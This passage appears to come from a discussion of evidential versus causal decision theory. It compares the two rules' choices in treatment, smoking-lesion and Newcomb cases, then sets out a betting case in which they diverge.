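| Treatment: choice unrelated to the patient's unknown blood pressure | Decline | Treat | Treat |
| Treatment: choice tracks it as the doctors' choices did | Decline | Decline | Treat |
| Lesion: choice unrelated to the lesion | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Lesion: choice arises as in the population | Abstain | Abstain | Smoke |
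| Newcomb: player typical of earlier players | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb: player knows everything the predictor examined | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |

In the treatment rows, blood pressure is a common cause of treatment and recovery. With a good model, EDT and CDT lead to the same choice in three of the six rows. In the other three, the agent's act is still evidence about something that matters to her but that she cannot influence, so the two rules lead to different choices.

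*Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a case where the conflict is as sharp as possible. Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

The case depends on the causes of Suzie's choice, which CDT ignores, and not on its effects. She is certain to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and certain to win $1 if she takes Bet 2, so EDT recommends Bet 2. CDT recommends Bet 1, because it pays $9 more whether or not P is true. Suzie can agree with a follower of CDT about what her choice affects and still take Bet 2.
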